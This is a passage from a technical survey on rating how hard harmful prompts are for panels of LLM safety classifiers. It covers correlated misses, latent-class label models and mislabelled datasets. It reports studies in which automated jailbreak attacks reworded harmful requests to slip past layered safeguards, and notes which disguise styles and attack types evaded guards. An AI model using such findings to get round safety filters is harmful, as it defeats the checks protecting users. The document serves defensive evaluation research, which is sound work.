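In the bottom row, the two classifiers do better than independent classifiers would. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. Kabir and colleagues' results for Bangla prompts are a mild example, since writing the prompts in Latin letters made them harder for two guards but slightly easier for Llama Guard 3.

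Littlewood and Miller also worked out that if a system fails only when every member fails, and the methods are equally good, it is best to use all the methods as evenly as possible. With five members and three methods (A, B and C), for example, two As, two Bs and a C are better than three As, a B and a C. An even spread also helps an evaluator who is building a panel to measure difficulty rather than to block prompts, because it stops one method's weaknesses from dominating the ratings.

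### Relatives in the panel

Real guards are rarely independent draws. Two may start from the same base model, learn from the same dataset or enforce the same policy. Each of these can make them miss the same prompt for reasons that wouldn't affect other guards. This adds a third term to Eckhardt and Lee's formula:

P(both miss) = mean² + variance of difficulty + average covariance on a given prompt

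The last term is zero for independent classifiers. At the other extreme, two copies of one classifier share every miss. In the set with miss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, both copies would miss 30% of the prompts. This is the sum of 0.09 from the squared mean, 0.04 from the variance in difficulty and 0.17 from the last term.

The joint miss rate alone isn't enough to separate the last two terms. Two unrelated classifiers jointly miss 13% of that set. Two somewhat similar classifiers, with a correlation of 0.19, would also jointly miss 13% of a set in which every prompt has a difficulty of exactly 0.3.

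ExpGuard rates a prompt as hard if at least three of the four guards in its panel misclassify it, and three of those guards come from the Llama Guard line. A weakness shared by those three could therefore make a prompt count as hard even if the fourth guard, WildGuard, classified it correctly.

### How many classifiers a panel is worth

If every pair of classifiers has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their average verdict is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times what it would be for K independent classifiers. The panel is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent classifiers, its effective size:

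K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Eight classifiers with ρ = 0.5 count for 8/4.5, or about 1.8. Adding more relatives barely helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Classifiers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |

For six misses out of eight, the Wilson interval for the miss rate is 0.41 to 0.93 if the classifiers are independent. With an effective sample size of 1.8, it is roughly 0.18 to 0.98, which includes most possible miss rates.

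The ρ in this formula is the correlation between two classifiers' verdicts on prompts of the same difficulty. The correlation over a whole set of prompts is usually higher, because it also includes the differences in difficulty that the evaluator is trying to measure. In the set with miss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, classifiers whose verdicts are independent at each difficulty still have a correlation of 0.19 across prompts. Using that figure for ρ would count eight such classifiers as only 3.4 independent ones, when they should count as eight.

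One way to estimate the right ρ is to compare relatives with strangers. Let *M* be the average miss rate, *W* the share of prompts that two classifiers from the same family both miss, and *A* the same share for two classifiers from different families. If all the classifiers have similar miss rates and the families are unrelated, then

ρ = (*W* − *A*) / (*M* − *A*)

Suppose *M* is 30%, *A* is 13% and *W* is 20%. Then ρ is 0.07/0.17, or about 0.41, and four members of that family count as about 1.8 independent classifiers.

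### Seven safeguards around one chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how often different safeguards fail together. They placed seven around a chatbot, Vicuna-7B, and tested them with 100 harmful requests:

| Safeguard | Family |
|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | surface of the text |
| Statistic for odd tokens | surface of the text |
| Guard model | meaning |
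| Probe of the chatbot's middle layers | internal activations |
| Probe of its early layers | internal activations |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | start of the answer |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | perturbation |

Four of the safeguards, the two surface checks and the two probes, have an adjustable threshold. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each threshold to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions from an outside collection. But on the benchmark's harmless prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% and the early-layer probe 7%, while the two surface checks blocked none. So the four safeguards were not equally strict on the benchmark.

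Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability to tailored attacks:** whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when an automated attack rewords each request for each safeguard.
- **Shared failure on one prompt:** whether two safeguards fail on exactly the same text.
- **Failure of the whole stack:** how often an attack succeeds against all the safeguards working together.

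When a panel of classifiers rates a prompt, they all get the same text, so the panel measures shared failure on that prompt. Published results from attacks tailored to each classifier can't replace this measurement. Two classifiers might both be vulnerable on a given request, but only to different wordings, each of which the other would flag.

In all three cases, a safeguard fails when the chatbot gives a harmful answer. So unlike a classifier's miss, a failure also depends on the chatbot.

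With tailored attacks, the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack repeatedly on the chatbot with no safeguards, and the results of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded this, by at most 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty. The researchers conclude that they can't attribute the shared failures to any similarity between particular safeguards.

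Much of the overlap came from the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. It fell only 34% on a second chatbot, Llama 2, which refuses more readily, so how much of the overlap reflects difficulty depends on the chatbot.

They also fitted a model with one number for each safeguard and one for each request, the same form as the Rasch model. Differences between requests alone predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed correlation. This is weaker evidence than the check against the unprotected chatbot, because a blind spot shared by all seven safeguards would raise the model's difficulty estimates for the affected requests. The chatbot check measures difficulty without using the safeguards' results.

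Two families of safeguards had two members each, so the study could compare safeguards within a family. The two probes had the highest correlation of any pair, both before and after controlling for the requests (0.646 and 0.268). The correlations between the two surface checks were unremarkable (0.604 and 0.169). Neither result is much evidence about shared blind spots, because neither probe blocked any of the final prompts that the attack had tailored to it, and the token statistic also blocked nothing. These safeguards did almost nothing, so their results were nearly the same as those of the chatbot alone.

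The same problem produced a perfect correlation in the test on shared prompts. The text filter and the early-layer probe failed on exactly the same prompts out of 800 because neither blocked any, so both sets of failures depended only on the chatbot's own answers. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800, leaving too few failures to compare with those of the other classifiers. In a panel of ordinary classifiers, one that flagged nothing would add a miss to every prompt without helping to rank the prompts. An evaluator should therefore check that each classifier catches some prompts and misses others before interpreting their agreement.

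The guard model's results also depended on the attack. It let through 3% of attempts with the first attack and 19% with a second, which used a language model to reword requests. This guard would look almost impossible to fool if it were tested only on prompts from the first attack, and a difficulty rating based on those prompts would apply only to that style of disguise.

Shared misses are also a poor guide to how a whole stack will perform under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the requests that had succeeded against every one of the six safeguards other than the guard model when each was tested alone. That count predicted a 47% success rate against all six together, but the measured rate was 57%. Some safeguards change what the chatbot or later safeguards receive, and the attacker can adapt to the combination.

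### Chance in a single model's misses

Which prompts a model gets wrong depends partly on chance in its training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small chatbots to measure this effect. They started with 25 sets of pretraining data and trained three base models on each, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They then put each base model through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They sampled 20 responses from every chatbot to each of 3,212 disguised harmful prompts and compared how often each prompt got past each chatbot's refusals.

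| What two chatbots share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different base models | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

These correlations are corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 responses. Repeating pretraining on the same data with a new seed lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The gap between the top two rows appeared for all 25 datasets, and also when the researchers labelled some of the responses themselves. The data affected how often a chatbot failed overall much more than it affected which prompts the chatbot failed on.

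The most successful of 91 disguise styles also changed with the seed. The same style worked best on both chatbots in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in 27% of pairs trained on the same data from different seeds.

One model's failures are therefore partly an accident of its training. A prompt that gets past one chatbot may fail against another that its developers trained in exactly the same way. But the correlation of 0.779 between chatbots with different data and different seeds is still high, so much of what makes a prompt hard is common to all of them. (All 150 had the same safety training, which may account for some of it.)

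Judging by the same figures, a second model from the same base probably adds little to a panel. If the correlation of 0.811 between separate pretraining runs reflects what the prompts contribute, the other 0.189 is specific to a run. Chatbots with the same base model share 0.173 of the 0.189, or 92% of it. With ρ = 0.92, eight such models would count for about 1.1 independent ones.

This is close to a worst case for guards, because Chang and colleagues' closest pairs differed only in the order of their safety examples. Two companies that build guards on the same base model usually choose different examples and policies. The study also measured refusals by chatbots of at most a billion parameters, not verdicts by classifiers. It doesn't show how similar two guards remain when they share a base model but are trained on different safety data.

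Retraining can also change which items a classifier gets wrong. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) used about twice as much data to retrain a neural network that detects attacks in network traffic. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had classified correctly before. A new version of a guard may miss prompts that the old one caught, even if it is better overall. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly failures are correlated instead of assuming they are independent.

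### Checking ratings by family

An evaluator can check whether related guards influence the results by grouping the panel into families and comparing the families' ratings. The example below shows miss rates on three prompts for an invented panel of eight guards, with four in family L and two each in families M and N.

| Prompt | L | M | N | All eight guards | Without L | Average of the families |
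|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.75 |

Prompts 1 and 2 have the same overall rating, but leaving out family L shows that prompt 1 is hard only for that family, while prompt 2 is about equally hard for every family. The evaluator should leave out each family in turn, because a smaller family can also distort the ratings. If the order of the prompts stays much the same each time, no single family is responsible for that order.

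This check needs a panel with several families. Removing the three guards in the Llama Guard line from ExpGuard's panel would leave only WildGuard, and the panel's ratings could then only be 0 or 1.

Reporting a rating for each family avoids choosing one average. Someone who plans to use a guard from family M can look at that family's rating. But the rating for a family of two guards can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so per-family ratings are more reliable for groups of similar prompts than for single prompts.

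Giving each family one vote can also make the overall rating more precise. Suppose four of eight guards belong to one family, with ρ = 0.8, and the other four are unrelated to any other guard. A plain average of the eight is as precise as an average of 3.6 independent guards. Counting the family's average as one vote, alongside one for each unrelated guard, raises that to 5.2. Voting by family also changes the population that the rating describes, since a family with many guards no longer has more influence than a single unrelated guard.

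If two guards from the same family share no more misses than two from different families, there is little reason to group them that way. The evaluator may have to try several groupings, because two guards can have the same base model but different training data, or the reverse. Chang and colleagues' results make it sensible to group by base model first, but for guards the training data or the policy could matter more.

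None of these checks can detect a weakness that every family has. If all the guards were trained on the same public datasets, and those datasets contain no examples of a certain disguise, every family will miss prompts that use it. Those prompts' high difficulty ratings will be correct for current guards, but a new guard trained on a few suitable examples might catch them easily.

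## Can difficulty be estimated when nobody knows which prompts are harmful?

An evaluator can't count misses in unsorted user traffic, because some "safe" verdicts are correct and the evaluator doesn't know which. Latent-class models deal with this by estimating the harm labels and the classifiers' error rates together.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known latent-class model for raters comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene studied five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

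Applied to safety classifiers, the model has one number for the whole set, the share π of prompts that are harmful, and two for each classifier: its catch rate sₖ and its false-positive rate fₖ. For a given prompt, let

H = π × the product of sₖ for each classifier that flags it and 1 − sₖ for each that passes it

B = (1 − π) × the product of fₖ for each classifier that flags it and 1 − fₖ for each that passes it

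The probability that the prompt is harmful is then H/(H + B). The difficulty is that the rates depend on the labels and the labels depend on the rates. Expectation-maximization (EM) gets round this by alternating between them:

1. Give each prompt a provisional probability of being harmful, for example from the majority vote.
2. Estimate π and each classifier's two rates, counting each prompt as partly harmful and partly benign according to its probability.
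3. Recalculate every prompt's probability from the new rates, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted such a model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers had looked for thickening of the lining of the lungs. These are their estimated miss rates, with the majority vote for comparison:

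| Method | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Share of men with thickening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote as truth | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| Latent-class model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 5.4% |

The majority vote makes the readers look better because it counts a man as healthy if two of them missed his condition. Under the latent-class estimates, a man whom only reader 1 flagged still has a 27% chance of having the condition. But the estimates are rough because few of the men had the condition, and the miss rates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

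The model has three conditions, the first of which is that there are at least three raters. With R raters, the model has 2R + 1 unknowns, and the possible verdict patterns have 2ᴿ − 1 independent frequencies. Two raters give only three frequencies, too few to estimate five unknowns, while three raters give seven frequencies for seven unknowns.

The raters' errors must also be independent given a prompt's true class. Related classifiers break this condition, as the shared misses in the previous section did.

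Finally, the raters must do better than chance, meaning that they flag harmful prompts more often than benign ones. A guard that catches only 40% of harmful prompts still meets this condition if it flags 10% of benign ones. Without this condition, the model would fit equally well with the harmful and benign labels swapped. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid–Skene to language models acting as judges, uses agreement with the majority vote to determine which class is which.

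Even when the conditions hold, the model needs enough items to estimate the error rates. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined five language-model judges' ratings of news summaries and compared the results with human ratings. Dawid–Skene's rank correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.555 on 1,600 summaries to 0.529 on samples of 50, while that of an aggregator based on item response theory fell from 0.556 to 0.550. Dawid–Skene has to estimate 20 error rates for each judge on a five-point scale, but only two for a guard that outputs "safe" or "unsafe". A guard panel should therefore need fewer items, but only the harmful prompts provide information about catch rates, and there may be few of them.

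### Why the hardest prompts look harmless

Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, and five classifiers each catch 90% of the harmful prompts and flag 5% of the benign ones. Each flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by 0.9/0.05, or 18, and each pass divides them by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. If one classifier flags a prompt and four pass it, the odds that it is harmful are 18/9.5⁴, or about 0.0022.

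| Classifiers that flag the prompt | Probability that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 99.99% |
| 5 | over 99.99% |

If the prompt with one flag is harmful, its miss rate is 0.8 and it is among the hardest in the set. But the model gives it a 0.2% chance of being harmful and relabels it benign, which removes it from the difficulty ratings.

The 0.2% is correct only if a given classifier has the same chance of catching every harmful prompt. Dawid–Skene assumes this, so it cannot represent differences in difficulty. The same problem occurs with medical tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that conditional independence can fail because every test's sensitivity depends on how severe the condition is.

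Now suppose there are 1,000 benign prompts, 900 easy harmful prompts and 100 hard harmful prompts. Each classifier catches 98% of the easy harmful prompts and 18% of the hard ones, so it still catches 90% overall. On any one prompt, the classifiers' errors are independent. The table shows the expected number of prompts with each number of flags, and the result of fitting Dawid–Skene to those totals without the labels.

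| Flags | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | True share harmful | Dawid–Skene's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 774 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 41 | 204 | 17% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 46% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 87% | 63% |
| 4 or 5 | 897 | 0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A prompt with one flag has a 17% chance of being harmful, but Dawid–Skene labels everything with two flags or fewer as benign, including 96 of the 100 hard prompts. The classifiers' misses on those 96 prompts aren't counted, so their estimated catch rate is 98% when the true rate is 90%.

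The problem is hard to detect from the model's fit. The model predicts that 803, 259, 33, 6, 87 and 812 prompts will have zero to five flags, and the actual totals are 811, 244, 39, 8, 83 and 814. With 2,000 prompts, the model would usually pass a standard goodness-of-fit test.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* ranks verdicts by their risk of being wrong, using the entropy of the Dawid–Skene probability as a measure of uncertainty. In the first example, the prompt with one flag would have an entropy of 0.02 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1. The entropy of the raw vote, one against four, is 0.72 bits. A reviewer looking for hard harmful prompts would do better with the raw vote, although neither measure would pick out a prompt that no classifier flagged.

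### GLAD adds difficulty, up to a point

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed a model called GLAD that estimates each item's difficulty as well as its label. They tested it on images labelled by people, but note that the labelers can also be automatic classifiers. In GLAD,

P(classifier *k* labels prompt *i* correctly) = σ(αₖβᵢ)

where αₖ is the classifier's ability and βᵢ is a positive number that is smaller for harder prompts. A classifier with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when β = 2, 73% when β = 0.5 and 55% when β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the chance approaches 50%.

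In GLAD, competent classifiers therefore get even the hardest possible prompt right half the time. In the Rasch model, which has an answer key, the chance of catching a harmful prompt can fall to zero. GLAD can't represent a harmful prompt that each of five competent classifiers has an 80% chance of missing.

Suppose the five classifiers are equally able and only one flags a prompt. If the prompt is harmful, one classifier is right and four are wrong. GLAD fits this best by assigning each classifier a 50% chance of being right, which gives this pattern of verdicts a probability of (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. If the prompt is benign, four are right and one is wrong. The best fit is then an 80% chance of being right, which gives the pattern a probability of 8.2%. GLAD will therefore favour the benign label and rate the prompt as moderately difficult.

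GLAD can identify a hard harmful prompt even when most classifiers miss it, as long as it fools only the weak ones. Suppose one classifier has an ability of 4, the other four have an ability of 0.5, and β is 1. If only the strong one flags the prompt, the log-odds that it is harmful are 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2, or a probability of 88%. However, GLAD gives each classifier a single ability for both harmful and harmless prompts, so it can't properly describe a classifier that rarely misses a harmful prompt but raises many false alarms.

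In one simulation, Whitehill and colleagues had 50 labelers classify 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper reports 25 good labelers for every bad one, but the ratio was probably the reverse, because majority vote would otherwise have made almost no mistakes. The simulation shows that modelling difficulty can help, but it doesn't include items that labelers are more likely to get wrong than right, because even the bad labelers were right on 54% of the hard images.

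### Adding prompts with known labels

An evaluator can seed the unsorted set with prompts whose labels she already knows. She fixes those labels while the model estimates everything else, which Whitehill and colleagues call "clamping". She has to find or write seeds that are as hard as the harmful prompts in the traffic. If all her seeds resembled the easy prompts in the invented set, she would estimate a catch rate of 98%, and the estimated probability that a prompt with one flag is harmful would fall from 0.2% to 0.0004%.

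Even representative seeds don't fix Dawid–Skene by themselves, because they would give the correct average rates, 90% and 5%, which are the rates that produced the 0.2%. Counting how often harmful and benign seeds get exactly one flag works better. In the invented set, 4.1% of harmful prompts and 20.4% of benign ones get exactly one, which leads to the correct answer of 17%. But this method needs many seeds, because 500 harmful ones would include only about 20 with a single flag.

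*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses known labels to make up for having too few raters, only two language models that classify code comments. The researchers used 400 human labels to set the starting values for EM, along with priors that assume the raters are usually right. Starting values constrain the results less than clamped labels do, because later rounds of EM can move away from them.

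### Labelling a sample

The evaluator can also label some of the unsorted prompts. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated the equivalent for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, with five imperfect tests and a perfect one that only some people received. In one version, people with the same infection status differed in how readily they tested positive, much as harmful prompts differ in difficulty. With 250 people, 8% of them infected, and no perfect test, the average errors in the estimated catch rates ranged from −40 to +20 points, and in one run the estimated infected share was 37.5%.

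Giving the perfect test to 20% of the people reduced the average error in the catch rates to at most about 10 percentage points. These labels mattered much more than the choice of model. Koukounari and colleagues compared the ordinary latent-class model with two that allow for dependent errors. Without labels, even the model that had generated the data gave very inaccurate estimates. Goodness-of-fit tests also did not reliably distinguish between the models.

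For difficulty ratings, the evaluator can group the prompts by number of flags, label a random sample from each group, and weight each sample to represent its whole group. In the invented set, 244 prompts have one flag. If she labels 100 of them, she will find about 17 harmful ones. Each labeled prompt represents 2.44 prompts, so she will estimate that the group contains 41 harmful prompts, with a standard error of about 7. She still won't know which of the 144 unlabeled prompts are harmful, and each has about a 17% chance of being a hard harmful prompt.

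The number of labels needed rises steeply when harmful prompts are rare. If the same classifiers screen 100,000 prompts, of which 2% are harmful, they will unanimously pass about 75,900, including 74 harmful ones. A random sample of 500 from this group will usually contain no harmful prompts, and each one found will count as about 152 in the estimate. Measuring the hardest group could take thousands of human judgements, and privacy rules may forbid people from reading the prompts at all.

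*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) examines whether a limited set of labels is better used to calibrate every language-model judge or to choose a smaller panel. For difficulty ratings, dropping classifiers also makes the miss rates coarser.

### Adding a rater with different errors

A sixth classifier helps most if it catches the prompts that the other five miss. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful prompts, whether hard or easy, and flags 5% of benign ones. If it flags a prompt that only one of the original five flagged, the true probability of harm rises from 17% to 78%. But if the evaluator uses the average rates and assumes independent errors, her estimate rises only from 0.2% to 3.8%, and she still classes the prompt as benign. She needs a model that accounts for the first five's tendency to miss the same prompts.

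Such models have many more unknowns. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain that adding terms for the dependence between diagnostic tests can leave too little data for a unique answer.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives each pair of judges a number for how strongly their votes go together, which can differ between the two classes. With five classifiers, the model has 31 unknowns, as many as the independent quantities the data provide, so nothing is left over to test the fit.

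They prove that a method can perform much worse if it ignores dependence between judges. In one of their examples, every judge votes "yes" half the time on each class, but the judges tend to agree on only one of the classes. A method that assumes independence cannot use these votes to tell the classes apart, while one that measures agreement becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows. They also report better results than the classical methods on three real tasks, including toxicity, with six language models as judges.

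This advantage may not carry over to the hardest harmful prompts. Agreement is informative in that example because only one class produces it. Safety classifiers also agree on most benign prompts, and in the invented set all five pass 77% of them. A unanimous "safe" verdict could therefore mean that a prompt is benign or that it is harmful but extremely hard to detect. Latent-class studies of language-model judges are now fairly common, but none appears to have fitted a latent-class model to the verdicts of dedicated safety classifiers.

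### CorrectGuard

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a separate model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. The method is meant for companies whose privacy rules stop staff from reading users' prompts. The model receives only the prompt and the guard's verdict, not the guard's score or internal workings. Where even software may not read the prompt, the model instead receives a noisy 3,072-bit "fingerprint" computed from it.

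CorrectGuard needs labels, but not for the traffic it monitors. Faulkner and colleagues tested each method on each of 13 labelled public datasets after fitting it on the other 12. The best results came from giving GPT-5.4 instructions and ten labelled examples. The table shows averages over the 13 held-out datasets, using the most accurate of three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 for each guard.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Harmful inputs missed | Accuracy of GPT-5.4 | Wrong verdicts that GPT-5.4 spotted | Accuracy with fingerprints |
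|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 58% | 59% | 84% | 72% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 46% | 79% | 61% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 69% | 49% | 83% | 62% | 72% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy here is how often it correctly judged whether the guard was right. Trusting every guard verdict would score the same as the guard's own accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored 11 to 26 points higher than that, and the fingerprints added little.

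To judge whether a "safe" verdict is correct, GPT-5.4 has to judge whether the prompt is harmful. It is therefore acting as an extra classifier, and much of the gain may come from its being stronger than the guards. Comparing these results with GPT-5.4's own classifications of the same prompts, made without seeing the verdict, would show how much the verdict adds. Several of the datasets consist of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a chatbot processes) rather than ordinary harmful requests. A guard may miss these because its policy doesn't cover them, and an evaluator model could learn to predict those misses without learning which harmful requests are hard.

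Faulkner and colleagues trained smaller models for the task, which gave a probability that each verdict was correct. These probabilities were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar datasets. Even in the best case, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 21 points on average, so an evaluator shouldn't use these probabilities to estimate how many harmful prompts a panel missed.

The ranking was more useful. The guards' error rates were 33 to 44% across all verdicts. When the researchers kept only the 37.5 to 52% of verdicts that the best models scored highest, the error rate fell to 15%. They needed the test labels to find those cut-offs. An evaluator without labels could still use the ranking to decide which of the panel's "safe" verdicts people should check first, if they are allowed to read the prompts.

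## Are the prompts that every classifier misses hard or mislabelled?

When every classifier in a panel passes a prompt labelled harmful, the label may be wrong. Classifiers pass most benign prompts, so a benign prompt mislabelled as harmful will usually receive the highest possible difficulty rating. A few mislabelled prompts can therefore make up much of the top of the ranking.

### How wrong labels fill the top group

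If 20 of 1,000 prompts labelled harmful are actually benign, and five independent classifiers each pass 95% of benign prompts, all five will pass about 15 of the 20 (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Those 15 count as misses because they are labelled harmful. If all five classifiers also miss 2% of the 980 truly harmful prompts, that adds about 20 more. About 44% of the prompts that all five miss are then mislabelled, compared with 2% of the whole set.

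The problem shrinks quickly as more classifiers catch a prompt. The table assumes that 4% of the truly harmful prompts are caught by only one classifier, and 6% by only two.

| Misses out of 5 | Truly harmful | Actually benign | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 44% |
| 4 | 39.2 | 4.1 | 9% |
| 3 | 58.8 | 0.4 | 0.7% |
| 0 to 2 | 862.4 | 0.02 | under 0.01% |

In general, if a share ε of the labels is wrong, the mislabelled share of the top group is

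ε*b* / (ε*b* + (1 − ε)*h*)

where *b* is the chance that the whole panel passes a mislabelled prompt and *h* is the chance that it misses a truly harmful one. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Share of top group mislabelled |
|---|---|
| As above | 44% |
| 5% of the labels are wrong, not 2% | 67% |
| All five classifiers miss 0.5% of harmful prompts, not 2% | 76% |
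| Each classifier flags 30% of the mislabelled prompts, not 5% | 15% |

The third row shows that better classifiers make the problem worse, because they catch more of the truly harmful prompts, so mislabelled prompts make up a larger share of those they miss. The last row is probably the most realistic correction, because benign prompts that end up in a harmful set tend to look suspicious, and guards are likely to flag them more often than they flag ordinary chat.

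Sreedhar and colleagues excluded samples that their guard never got right. Removing the top group in the same way wouldn't solve this problem, because in the first example it would discard the 20 hardest prompts in the set along with the 15 mislabelled ones.

### Where wrong labels come from

Some wrong labels are annotator mistakes, like the harmless fragments that GLiGuard's developers found marked unsafe. Others come from merging datasets with different labelling policies. Mishra and colleagues pooled prompts from four public sources and kept each source's own labels, so "malicious" means a harmful instruction in one source but a prompt injection in two others. A guard that looks only for harmful content could be correct to let a prompt injection through.

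Researchers who reuse a dataset also adopt its definition of harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes practitioners who did this, some of whom found labelling errors in the data. One practitioner used OpenAI's moderation classifier to find adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose responses Llama Guard classified as harmful. A dataset built this way contains no prompts that OpenAI's classifier missed, and Llama Guard's mistakes can become wrong labels.

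Wrong labels can also go unnoticed if a classifier on the panel helped to label the prompts. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) used GPT-4 for its dataset's first harm labels and warns that this may give GPT-4 a slight advantage as a classifier. Suppose one of the five classifiers in the example had supplied all the labels and gave the same verdicts when tested. It would flag all 20 mislabelled prompts, so at most four classifiers would miss each one. But any harmful prompt that it passed would have been labelled benign, so the set would contain no prompts that all five miss.

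Borderline requests may have no single right label. When people compared pairs of examples from *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images and text with five safety levels, they judged two examples from the same level equally risky only 67.6% of the time. Most of the remaining ambiguity was between neighbouring levels. Reducing such a scale to "safe" and "unsafe" puts a cut-off between two neighbouring levels.

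Rewriting a harmful prompt can also remove the harm. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, includes prompts rewritten in slang and dialect. One of them, filed under negative stereotyping, no longer asks for anything harmful, only how a family restaurant in Mumbai could keep its daily accounts digitally instead of on paper. Another asks for a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. The harm depends on knowing that "bird" is slang for a woman, and some chatbots wrote about an actual bird. Translation causes similar errors, as with the Bengali request in which hot-wiring a car became warming it up.

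*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes two precautions against mislabelled prompts. The developers replaced invalid or incomplete rewrites, and they kept an original prompt only if at least two of 12 chatbots had given a response that their automated judge called unsafe. The second rule gives some evidence that a prompt is harmful, but the judge's mistakes weaken that evidence. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, independently each time, a harmless prompt would still have a 12% chance of getting at least two flags.

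### Measured error rates

In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix and agreed with the original labels for 72.5% of them. Another 12.3% of the prompts were originally labelled harmful but the annotators judged them safe, and the remaining 15.2% were originally labelled safe but the annotators judged them harmful.

If 12.3% of the labels in the opening example were wrong, 84% of the top group would be mislabelled. If each guard flagged 30% of the mislabelled prompts, that share would be 54%. But some of the 12.3% are probably borderline requests, which another group of annotators might label the same way the dataset does.

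The 15.2% of supposedly safe prompts that annotators relabelled as harmful also matter, because harmful prompts labelled safe are left out of a difficulty ranking. Annotators relabelled 18.7% of the supposedly safe adversarial prompts as harmful, compared with 7.0% of the non-adversarial ones. The paper suggests that adversarial framing hides harmful intent from automated labellers more than from people. If so, the set of "known harmful" prompts omits some of the hardest ones and also includes some benign ones.

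*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o mini to relabel 119,561 prompts from eight safety datasets for image generators. The model labelled about 25.6% of them benign. The "benign" class included prompts meant as starting points for harmful variants and prompts too obfuscated for a person to easily recognise as harmful, so this figure isn't a label error rate. An evaluator who removed the whole class would delete some of the hard prompts she was trying to find.

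Reviewers who can see the existing label may find fewer errors. For *ATBench* (2026), a set of records of AI agents at work, two reviewers checked each of 1,000 records with its labels visible, and a third settled disagreements. They changed five of the safe or unsafe labels and 165 of the more detailed ones. The low number of changes to the safe or unsafe labels may mean that those labels were good, or that the reviewers tended to accept the existing labels.

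Other published error rates are for judgements of chatbots' responses, not of prompts, so they can't be used for ε in the formula. They do matter when researchers decide whether a prompt is harmful from a judge's verdict on the response.

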